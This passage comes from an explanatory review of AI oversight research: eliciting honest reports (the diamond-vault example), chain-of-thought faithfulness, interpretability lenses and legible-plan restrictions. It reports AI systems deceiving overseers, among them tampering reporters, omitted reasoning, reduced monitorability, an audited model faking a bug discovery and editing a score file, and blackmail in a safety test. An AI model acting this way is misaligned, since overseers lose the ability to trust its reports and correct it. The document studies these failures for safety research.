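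In the town's case, the chain reaches people in year ten who can object to plan B. But the AI can predict their objection only if it can predict the deaths, so the chain depends on long-range forecasts as much as answering the operator's question did.

Christiano and colleagues attach several conditions to this scheme. It has to be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gains influence and keeps options open. People have to accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for them to work out what is good. Both the AI and the people have to be capable of basic reasoning about the situation. In earlier work, Christiano also required that people be able to compete with their AI in other respects.

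Small errors in choosing the next person could build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a risk people already take, because everyone's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. But in ordinary life no system searches a vast number of possible tomorrows for the one people will like best. Such a search is much more likely than chance to find the cases where their judgement is wrong.

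### The diamond and the camera

The discussion so far assumes that the AI answers honestly. Christiano and colleagues devote most of their work to the harder problem of training an AI to do so.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes in what the camera has seen so far and a possible sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second network learns to imitate their ratings. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second network rates highest. People don't have to understand the actions, some of which are far too complicated for them to follow.

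The video also looks good if the AI swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but an AI that is good enough at planning may find a way to make all the videos look good.

The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict what the camera will show afterwards. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in difficult ones.

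Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, applies the map *c* to the predictor's own model of what is happening. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that. Christiano's formula for it is:

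simulated answer = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

This formula contains neither *c* nor *P*′. The AI's world-model contributes only the predicted video ω, and the human world-model supplies everything else. In simple cases the two reporters agree, because people who watch the video draw the right conclusion. When tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

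A small change to the town example shows the same failure. Under a plan C, 300 people die as before, but tiny machines also alter the town's cameras and records so that the town appears to have 1,000 living residents in year ten. A direct translator reports 700 people alive, while a human simulator reports 1,000. An AI that chose plans by the simulator's answers would rate plan C as highly as plan A, so asking about consequences, which exposed plan B, would not expose plan C.

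A missing concept can matter even when the operator asks only about familiar things. People know what a diamond is and what it means to be alive, but they may lack a concept needed to understand the tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe a possible attack that corrupts a computer's memory through physical principles that people don't know, under conditions that look harmless.

### Why training might favour the simulator

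Both reporters get every training question right, so the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the simulator copies it and scores higher.

The simulator may also be simpler. It needs a copy of the human world-model and a way to draw conclusions from it, and neither becomes more complicated as the predictor grows. The direct translator needs a definition of every human concept in the predictor's terms. If the predictor describes the world as atoms or fields, even a definition of "person" would need several layers of description. Christiano admits that his argument for this is shaky. The two world-models describe the same world, so the map between them might be short.

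One way to favour the direct translator is to find training questions that the simulator gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The person running the vault exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. A simulator that copies this observer answers wrongly. One that copies an ideal observer, who checks all 100 flaws, answers correctly but still misses any attack that no person could think of.

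AI assistants could teach people more, so that the training questions covered cleverer attacks. A gap might still remain if human-style science is less efficient than training opaque networks, and Christiano later conceded to Yudkowsky that it may be. For example, a future version of AlphaFold might cost far less to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on calculations the predictor makes late, but in some cases this would reward a dishonest reporter. The penalty should favour the direct translator over the simulator, because the simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that a theft will happen. Suppose, however, that a robber disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody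 will ever find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what people will believe therefore finishes sooner than an honest one.

Christiano also hoped that developers could train against answers that change suddenly when the situation changes slightly. If a hacked camera shows a cat in an empty room, the map *c* produces a human history in which someone hacked the camera, while the simulator's answers match a history in which the cat is there. If the hack were slightly clumsier and people could see it, the simulator's story would switch from a real cat to a hacked camera, while the direct translator's would hardly change. But he couldn't find a reliable way to say which situations are close together in the AI's own terms.

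A related proposal is to look for strange patterns across many answers. Suppose the AI really saves the diamond 1 per cent of the time, and people think it tampers with the camera 1 per cent of the time. After some innocent-looking action, such as reading the same memory location over and over, the predictor's estimate of the chance of tampering rises to 49 per cent. People don't know the action matters, so they still say 1 per cent. After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time.

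The human simulator has to explain these safe-looking videos in human terms. People consider a real rescue and tampering equally likely, so the simulator reports each about 25 per cent of the time. It almost never reports both together, although two unrelated events at those rates would coincide about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time, a rescue 1 per cent of the time, and both about 0.5 per cent of the time, as expected if the two are unrelated. Developers could penalise the simulator for reporting both together too rarely, without knowing how the tampering works.

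A dishonest reporter might learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspected that there would always be a way to do this, and that it could take little computation, but they called their argument far from conclusive. They also applied a very strict standard, rejecting any method that a single conceivable predictor could defeat. A method that fails this standard may still work on real networks.

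So far, experiments have not found a method that works reliably. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will answer hard ones well, and techniques that use no human answers. They built data sets around three difficulties that developers might realistically face. Combining the two kinds of technique sometimes helped, but no technique or combination did well on all three.

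### The Alignment Research Center's work since 2021

In December 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. The centre has since shifted from trying to train a direct translator to trying to explain why networks behave as they do.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example again, with a narrower aim. In ordinary cases, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is still there. When it predicts the same picture for a new plan, the developers would check whether it does so for the same reason. If not, they could reject the plan without knowing what the new reason is.

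This check would catch a hacked camera, but it might also reject good plans that work in unfamiliar ways. To someone who has only seen houses cooled by ice and streams, an air conditioner would seem to cool a house for an abnormal reason. The check separates familiar causes from new ones, so an operator who wants the benefits of new mechanisms has to allow some unfamiliar causes.

It also requires a way to identify why a network produces a given output. The Alignment Research Center says it is trying to combine interpretability with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. It has published a theoretical paper on backdoors, which are hidden features that make a network misbehave on particular inputs. An online index, *Alignment Research Center*, lists two of its posts from autumn 2024 on estimating the chance of very rare behaviour in networks.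 Such estimates matter because ordinary testing might never reveal a catastrophic action.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at the centre, has written a series of posts about the obstacles it faces. One is how to score explanations so that a search for good ones can succeed. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender of the approach compares this with ordinary training, where networks learn when to memorise separate facts, such as that apples fall and pears fall, and when to compress them into a theory, though one might have doubted that they could. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because developers can score a network by whether its predictions come true, and nobody has found an equally good score for explanations.

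Christiano returned to run the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he says that its plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that the centre achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

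He gives the language model GPT-5.6 as an example of the current state of knowledge. To find out how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, people have to run it, because nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He adds that when a model fails, people can't yet tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong. An operator who asks how many people will be alive in year ten therefore has no general way to tell whether a direct translator or a human simulator is answering.

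### Whether translation depends on values

A direct translator is appealing partly because developers could train it without settling what people value. They would ask it only factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and people would use the answers to make their own decisions. Robert Miles, Alex Flint and others doubt that factual questions can be separated from values in this way, because people often have to decide how an old concept applies to something new, and their decision depends on what they want the concept for.

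Flint gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. When a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence, the organisers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A translator trained only on factual answers about earlier pilots would have had no basis for choosing between those extensions.

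Flint tried to turn this into a proof that such a translator can't exist. Suppose a training method always produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people could not have judged. Developers could add the new cases to the training examples and repeat the process. Pooling the reporters' answers would be safe, because none of them gives a false "yes". If every round could add another case, the process would end only when the reporters could answer every case, including ones where people would have to rethink what a diamond is. A method that stopped earlier would need a way to determine where to stop. Flint argues that answering every case and determining where to stop both require knowledge of human values, which the training examples didn't contain.

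He presented this as early work and had no formal proof. One reply is that the argument assumes too much, because developers would have to keep finding networks with useful internal calculations for an ever larger set of cases. That is hard to believe if some of the cases have no clear answer. Another reply is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous". The AI would then look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, and nobody would have to decide what counts as a diamond in the strange cases. Christiano and colleagues take a similar view about people. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the operator should reject the plan.

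But a reporter may need to understand values even to recognise that a case is ambiguous. One example from the debate over Flint's argument is a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, so the dog seems healthy, but it starves because its reversed body can't use ordinary food. Nobody would mind if the robot did the same to a diamond. An owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules could not have warned the reporter that this change matters for dogs but not for diamonds.

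The owner could still ask whether the dog will be alive in two months. As with plan B, where the delay is longer, asking about a later consequence exposes the problem. The objection is therefore fairly weak when the operator asks who will be alive.

It is much stronger against the strategy of keeping control until people know more, because that strategy also requires people to deliberate well. Suppose an AI answers every question so helpfully that people gradually stop arguing with one another. Some would say their deliberation had improved, and others that it had ended. A forecast could describe what people will do and say in any amount of detail without settling which side is right.

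### Answers that are true under the wrong interpretation

Another objection, from logic, applies even to a translator that never says anything it counts as false. The translator needs an interpretation, a kind of dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to patterns inside the predictor. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the trainers' answers come out true, even if it links "diamond" to the predictor's pattern for eggs.

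More training examples rule out many accidental matches. Suppose developers check the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" against 20 cases, and the predictor contains a million on-off patterns that have nothing to do with diamonds. If each pattern has a 50% chance of matching each case, about one in 2²⁰, or one in a million, will match all 20, so the developers should expect roughly one false match. With 40 cases, the chance for each pattern falls to about one in a trillion, and a false match becomes very unlikely.

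Extra examples don't rule out a reporter that works out what the trainers would say and then chooses an interpretation that makes it true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, and logicians have step-by-step methods for constructing one. Such a reporter would pass every test that relied on the trainers' answers. In practice it would be as bad as a human simulator, because the operator would hear only what people already believed.

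The remedy proposed alongside this objection is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who would examine parts of the predictor and say what each one represents. The reporter would learn to do the same. The experts could also follow the predictor through its training and note when each new concept appeared. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846, and a record of how a pattern in the predictor arose might similarly help fix what it stands for. This training would make the reporter use the predictor's structure, which training on the trainers' answers alone doesn't do. But the reporter would also copy the experts' mistakes, and experts can't yet interpret most of what happens inside a large network.

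Even when an AI's concepts are translated correctly into human terms, its answer can leave out something important. Suppose someone in 1763 is guarding a lump of jade in a vault. A century later, mineralogists discovered that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If an AI's plan turned the lump from jadeite into nephrite, the guard would ask whether the jade was still in the vault and receive an honest "yes". That answer would omit an important change if only jadeite had the property people would later care about.

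A better translator might test whether its answer would change if people drew finer distinctions, and warn them when it would. It would then tell the guard that the jade is still there, but that this answer leaves out something the science of the day can't explain. Such warnings would be more common with a more powerful AI. Operators could ignore them and trust the AI, or reject every plan that triggered one. Rejecting those plans might leave them with little more than human experts could have planned themselves.

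## What translations into human terms leave out

The guard who asks about jade loses one distinction that nobody in 1763 could have named. Translations of what present-day AI systems do lose more, and researchers have measured some of the losses. They have compared a model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced the answer, checked whether the reasoning that models write down is complete and readable, and turned the numbers inside networks into words to see what is lost. What matters most to an operator is whether the missing information would have changed the decision to approve a plan, regardless of the omission's size.

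### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's small language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does a simple sum. The researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features, patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a number ending in 9. They then followed which features influenced which others as the model reached its answer.

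The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel routes. In the first, which handles rough size, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the second, which handles only last digits, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it. The researchers traced the calculation again in the same conversation and found the two parallel routes. According to them, the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through whatever adjustments made its answers right, and nothing in the training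 made the explanations match the calculations.

The model does seem to use these features to calculate. The one for 6 plus 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. But their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even these successes capture a small fraction of what the model does.

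The schoolbook account misdescribes how the model did this sum, but it still proves that the answer is 95, so knowing the real method would not have changed anyone's mind about the answer. The real method matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with other sums. A person using the school method goes wrong mostly by forgetting a carry, so sums without one are fairly safe. If the model instead picks the number nearest its rough estimate that has the right last digit, an estimate of 89 would give 85, and an estimate of 101 would give 105. The model could be off by ten in either direction, whether or not the sum involved a carry.

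An operator who can check every step of an AI's explanation of its plan doesn't need to know whether those steps are what led the AI to the plan. But when the operator lacks the concept behind a step, they have to trust that the explanation is true, so inaccurate self-explanations do the most damage in this case.

### Hints that models used and did not mention

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, may not fully record how the model reached its conclusion. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, the model had presumably used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7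 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39 per cent of the time.

This kind of omission could easily change a decision. Suppose the hint is the operator's own opinion and the model simply agrees with it. The operator reads what looks like an independent argument for that opinion and becomes more confident. An operator who knew the model had only agreed would give the answer much less weight. The experiment did not measure how many operators would reject the answer, because it counted mentions of hints and involved no operators.

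Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem on ordinary questions. One sign of it is a model that contradicts itself, such as by answering "yes" both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A. If the model supports each answer with a different line of reasoning, at least one of those arguments was probably made to fit the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

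*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several other tests, in which researchers cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them, or paraphrased them to see whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that text. Another comparison found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested them only with hints about what the user believed.

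The review also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can detect behavior such as cheating from what the model writes. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor. Monitorability is more useful for vetting plans, because a muddled account that includes the one dangerous step helps a reviewer more than an accurate account that omits it.

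### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some chains of thought contain stretches of apparent gibberish. Arun Jose described this in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, in which R1's reasoning was among the least legible. He used a copy of R1 hosted by an outside company, Targon. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post on LessWrong, repeated the experiment with a copy hosted by another company, Novita. In both experiments, R1 made three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions, and another AI model scored its reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

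| | Targon's copy | Novita's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scored 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second copy produced more readable text and answered the questions better, so the gibberish probably came largely from a faulty installation. No official copy remained for comparison, because DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service. Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

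He still worried that illegible reasoning might help a model reach the right answer, even if readable reasoning would have helped more. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, he had found very little overall correlation between how readable the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. He argued that if models can make better use of some text than people can, that is a problem for monitoring, whatever causes the gibberish. A commenter replied that such text has its own structure, which people could learn if they tried.

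Unreadable text, unlike an unmentioned hint, lets the operator see that something is missing. In Jose's experiment, refusing to act on it would also have discarded mostly wrong answers. On the questions where the Targon copy's reasoning was least readable, 78 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent for the Novita copy on the same questions.

Refusing AI output because its reasoning contains nonsense means giving up more when the answers are good, and training can produce that combination. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics. Several setups, especially those that made the models' word choice more random, produced models with high accuracy whose reasoning contained nonsensical fragments.

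Readability also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines whether a weaker model can follow a stronger model's written reasoning, since developers may use cheap, weak models as monitors. An operator who lacks a concept is in much the same position as the weak model, even when every sentence is grammatical.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its chain of thought is less useful to a monitor for a different reason. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the fall in monitorability as "a substantial decrease".

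Incriminating information would, by definition, change an operator's decision, so omitting it is more serious than giving a wrong account of addition. But the evidence that Astra omits it comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Those tests show what Astra can leave out, but they are much weaker evidence of what it leaves out in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text.

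OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flags rely partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes down less incriminating material will receive fewer of them without behaving any better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model other than reading its reasoning.

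Future models may write down even less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes the reaction to reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers several times and so can do more work between written words. The experts it quotes mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. They were less worried that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

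### Rebuilding a network's numbers

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model writes by examining its activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it processes each piece of text. The trouble is that a single neuron usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of features:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

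Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the pattern for one feature, and each *a* measures how strongly that feature is present. There may be millions of possible features, but training pushes almost all of the *a* values to zero, so a person has to interpret only the few features whose values are not zero. The sum never reproduces *h* exactly, and the part it misses has no labels because no features represent it.

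In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. To test how much the information lost in reconstruction mattered, they replaced the original activations with the reconstructed ones as the model predicted text. With 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

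That comparison can overstate or understate the loss. Prediction errors fall slowly as developers add computing power, so a small increase in errors is equivalent to a large cut in computing power, even though most of the model's knowledge must have survived. But a tenfold difference in computing power can also separate a model that can do a difficult task from one that can't. Nobody can tell from the total error whether the lost knowledge was about punctuation or chemistry.

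*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the increase in prediction error the splice cost and distinguishes it from how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. The usual measure of closeness is the share of variance that the autoencoder fails to explain:

unexplained share = average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and *h̄* is the average one. This looks good too easily when most of the variation lies along a single direction. Suppose that direction carries 90 per cent of the variance and the autoencoder gets it exactly right, but loses half of everything else. The unexplained share is only 5 per cent (half of the remaining 10), although half of the content outside that direction has gone. The study therefore also calculates the share with the dominant direction removed, which in this example gives 50 per cent.

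Lindsey and colleagues kept the leftover part in their diagrams as "error nodes", which they could not interpret but could see feeding into the answer. If most of what drives a decision passes through error nodes, an operator could take that as a warning that the readable part of the diagram explains little of the decision.

### Models that describe activations in English

Even a perfect list of features needs somebody to interpret it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In one demonstration, they had trained a model to play a version of Taboo, guiding the user towards the word "tree" without using it. The oracle revealed both the purpose of the game and the secret word.

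The researchers could tell that the oracle was right because they had chosen the word themselves. Nobody can check an oracle this way on a real plan whose workings are unknown. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that tests with known answers can also make an oracle look better than it is. Activations contain a lot of information about the text a model has just read, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer as any reader would, without reporting anything the model has worked out. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator and fails where it does, because the operator already has the text. The paper proposes better training conversations and gives the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once, but its authors think most of the improvement is still to come.

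Natural language autoencoders, a successor that Anthropic published in May 2026, have a built-in check on their descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can compare a description of an activation with the truth, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) therefore uses two models. The first turns an activation into an English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out something large should score badly.

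Like the plug-in evaluation of new words, though, this check shows only that a description works on a model, so the pair could in principle end up using machine-only synonyms. According to the paper's abstract, the descriptions read as plausible and become more informative during training, even though training rewards only accurate rebuilding. But a plausible description is weak evidence of whether a model uses concepts that people would find implausible.

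Suppose a model is reading a baking recipe and the description of its activation says that the text is about dogs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls this kind of description implausible rather than false because, although it is probably wrong, nobody can rule out that something to do with dogs plays a part in the calculation. If an AI had a concept unfamiliar to humans, an accurate description of it might look just like one of these errors, and an operator would be inclined to dismiss it.

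These descriptions have already changed at least one practical decision. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. But the researchers had already noticed this fault, and tracing a known fault is easier than vetting a plan that shows no sign of one.

### The words a model is ready to produce

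In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of the activation that a model can put into words, instead of trying to describe the whole activation. They then asked what the model does with that part.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the activation at some layer ℓ. This change alters the numbers in the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and so alters what the model is likely to write. The researchers averaged the effect over 1,000 pieces of text:

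*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Gurnee and colleagues then used *J*_ℓ to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model could write if the occasion arose, not only what it is about to write in one setting. The J-space is their name for the part of the activation that a few of these word patterns, usually 25 at most, can account for.

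Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". Partway through the network, the lens shows the word "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time.

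The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, so a reader of the lens misses the rest, but variance is a poor measure of importance. The researchers took the full patterns for various concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the part inside the J-space for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside. For silent reasoning steps such as "spider", swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside changed it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

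A translation can omit most of an activation and still keep most of what determines an answer. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download, so the claims are less likely to reflect something peculiar to Claude.

### What happens outside the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once while everything else runs automatically. They tested the comparison with a passage in Spanish. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent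 Spanish. The calculation that kept the text in Spanish did not depend on the part of the model that could name the language.

Another test used text with lines of a fixed length. The model has to track how many characters it has written to break a line in the right place. While it was continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46". Numbers did appear in the lens this time, and the same replacement changed the answer to "65".

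The line-length result shows that processing a model doesn't report need not involve alien concepts, since counting letters is familiar to humans. A good question can lead the model to report such information, but an operator who doesn't suspect that a count matters won't ask for one.

Much of what lies outside the J-space is probably harmless. When the researchers compared the J-space with a sparse autoencoder's features, those outside it were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. When they suppressed the J-space's strongest contents, the model still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working. A complicated new plan presumably needs many steps of reasoning, so much of that reasoning should pass through either the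 J-space or the written text, where people have some chance of reading it. Looped networks might weaken this argument by giving a model more room to reason without writing.

Gurnee and colleagues think that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space if the model had practised that behaviour enough, as with writing Spanish. Another reason for caution is that exchanging the patterns for number words often failed to change the model's answers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or those patterns don't match the way it represents numbers.

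Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, compare a model's explanation of how it adds 36 + 59 to the explanations people make up for mental processes they can't observe. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they suggest that the J-space may have a similar limit, though they say the evidence isn't yet sufficient. If they are right, asking a model to be more honest about its arithmetic would not help, because the part of the model that produces the explanation has no access to the real method.

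### Omissions that would change a decision

The clearest example of an omission that matters comes from a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related words and reran the test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7 per cent.

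Someone deciding whether to release the model might reasonably treat 0 per cent and 7 per cent differently. But in 71 per cent of the original runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so an attentive reader would already have known that the good result was open to doubt. The lens mainly added a way to remove that suspicion and see how the model behaved without it. In more than nine out of ten of the altered runs, the model still declined to blackmail anyone, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

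In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for during a pre-release audit, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens before any word suggesting deception appeared in the text, which anyone about to act on the bug report would want to know. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar case from the same audit, in which "manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system they measured.

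All of these examples involve concepts people have, such as tests, fraud and blackmail. The researchers who chose them also knew, or could work out, what the model had done. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and regards it mainly as a source of hypotheses for auditors to check. To learn how much an omission matters for vetting, researchers could give two groups of operators the same plans, tell only one group what the translation had left out, and count how many decisions differ. The rates for hints, legibility and word swaps can't replace that count because they measure models and texts, not operators' decisions.

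The lens is likely to be weakest on concepts that people lack. It can return only words in the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form only single tokens, so an unnamed concept can appear at best as a collection of related words. After the model read "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". A lens limited to tenth-century vocabulary, applied to the mind of an air conditioner designer, might return "cold", "bellows" and "wet". The reader would learn roughly what the machine had to do with, but not how it worked.

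## Restricting an AI to plans people can follow

An operator who can't get a complete translation of a plan could restrict the AI to proposing legible plans, meaning ones its reviewers can follow without translation. Under this rule, the AI would have to offer the tenth-century reader something like thicker walls or a better icehouse instead of the blueprint for an air conditioner. People who favour the rule accept that it excludes some good plans, but they think this loss is justified because the rule also excludes plans whose harms no reviewer could have spotted.

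*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar requirement to the AI's description of the world. The design has three parts: a world-model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that works out a guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance of an unacceptable effect. The guarantee is only as good as the world-model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want one that people can audit. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification, though it can leave out other things, and where possible it should overstate those effects rather than understate them.

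This requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the planner itself can stay opaque. But the design gives no guarantee for a plan that works through something missing from the world-model. If the auditors' model contains no link between pressure and temperature, the verifier can't work out what an air conditioner will do to a house. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn suitable models themselves, by building a symbolic description alongside the network that makes predictions. But a program may be able to analyse such a description even if no person can read it, and the auditors would then still lack the concepts to judge the plan.

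A related proposal is for an AI to turn what it has learned into formally verified code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls this "a form of capability reduction", because the AI may have learned things that it can't express as such code. Similarly, a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually program a computer to do it, but can't program exactly how they recognise their own mother.

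### The price of the restriction

The legibility cost is the value lost when an AI may offer only legible plans:

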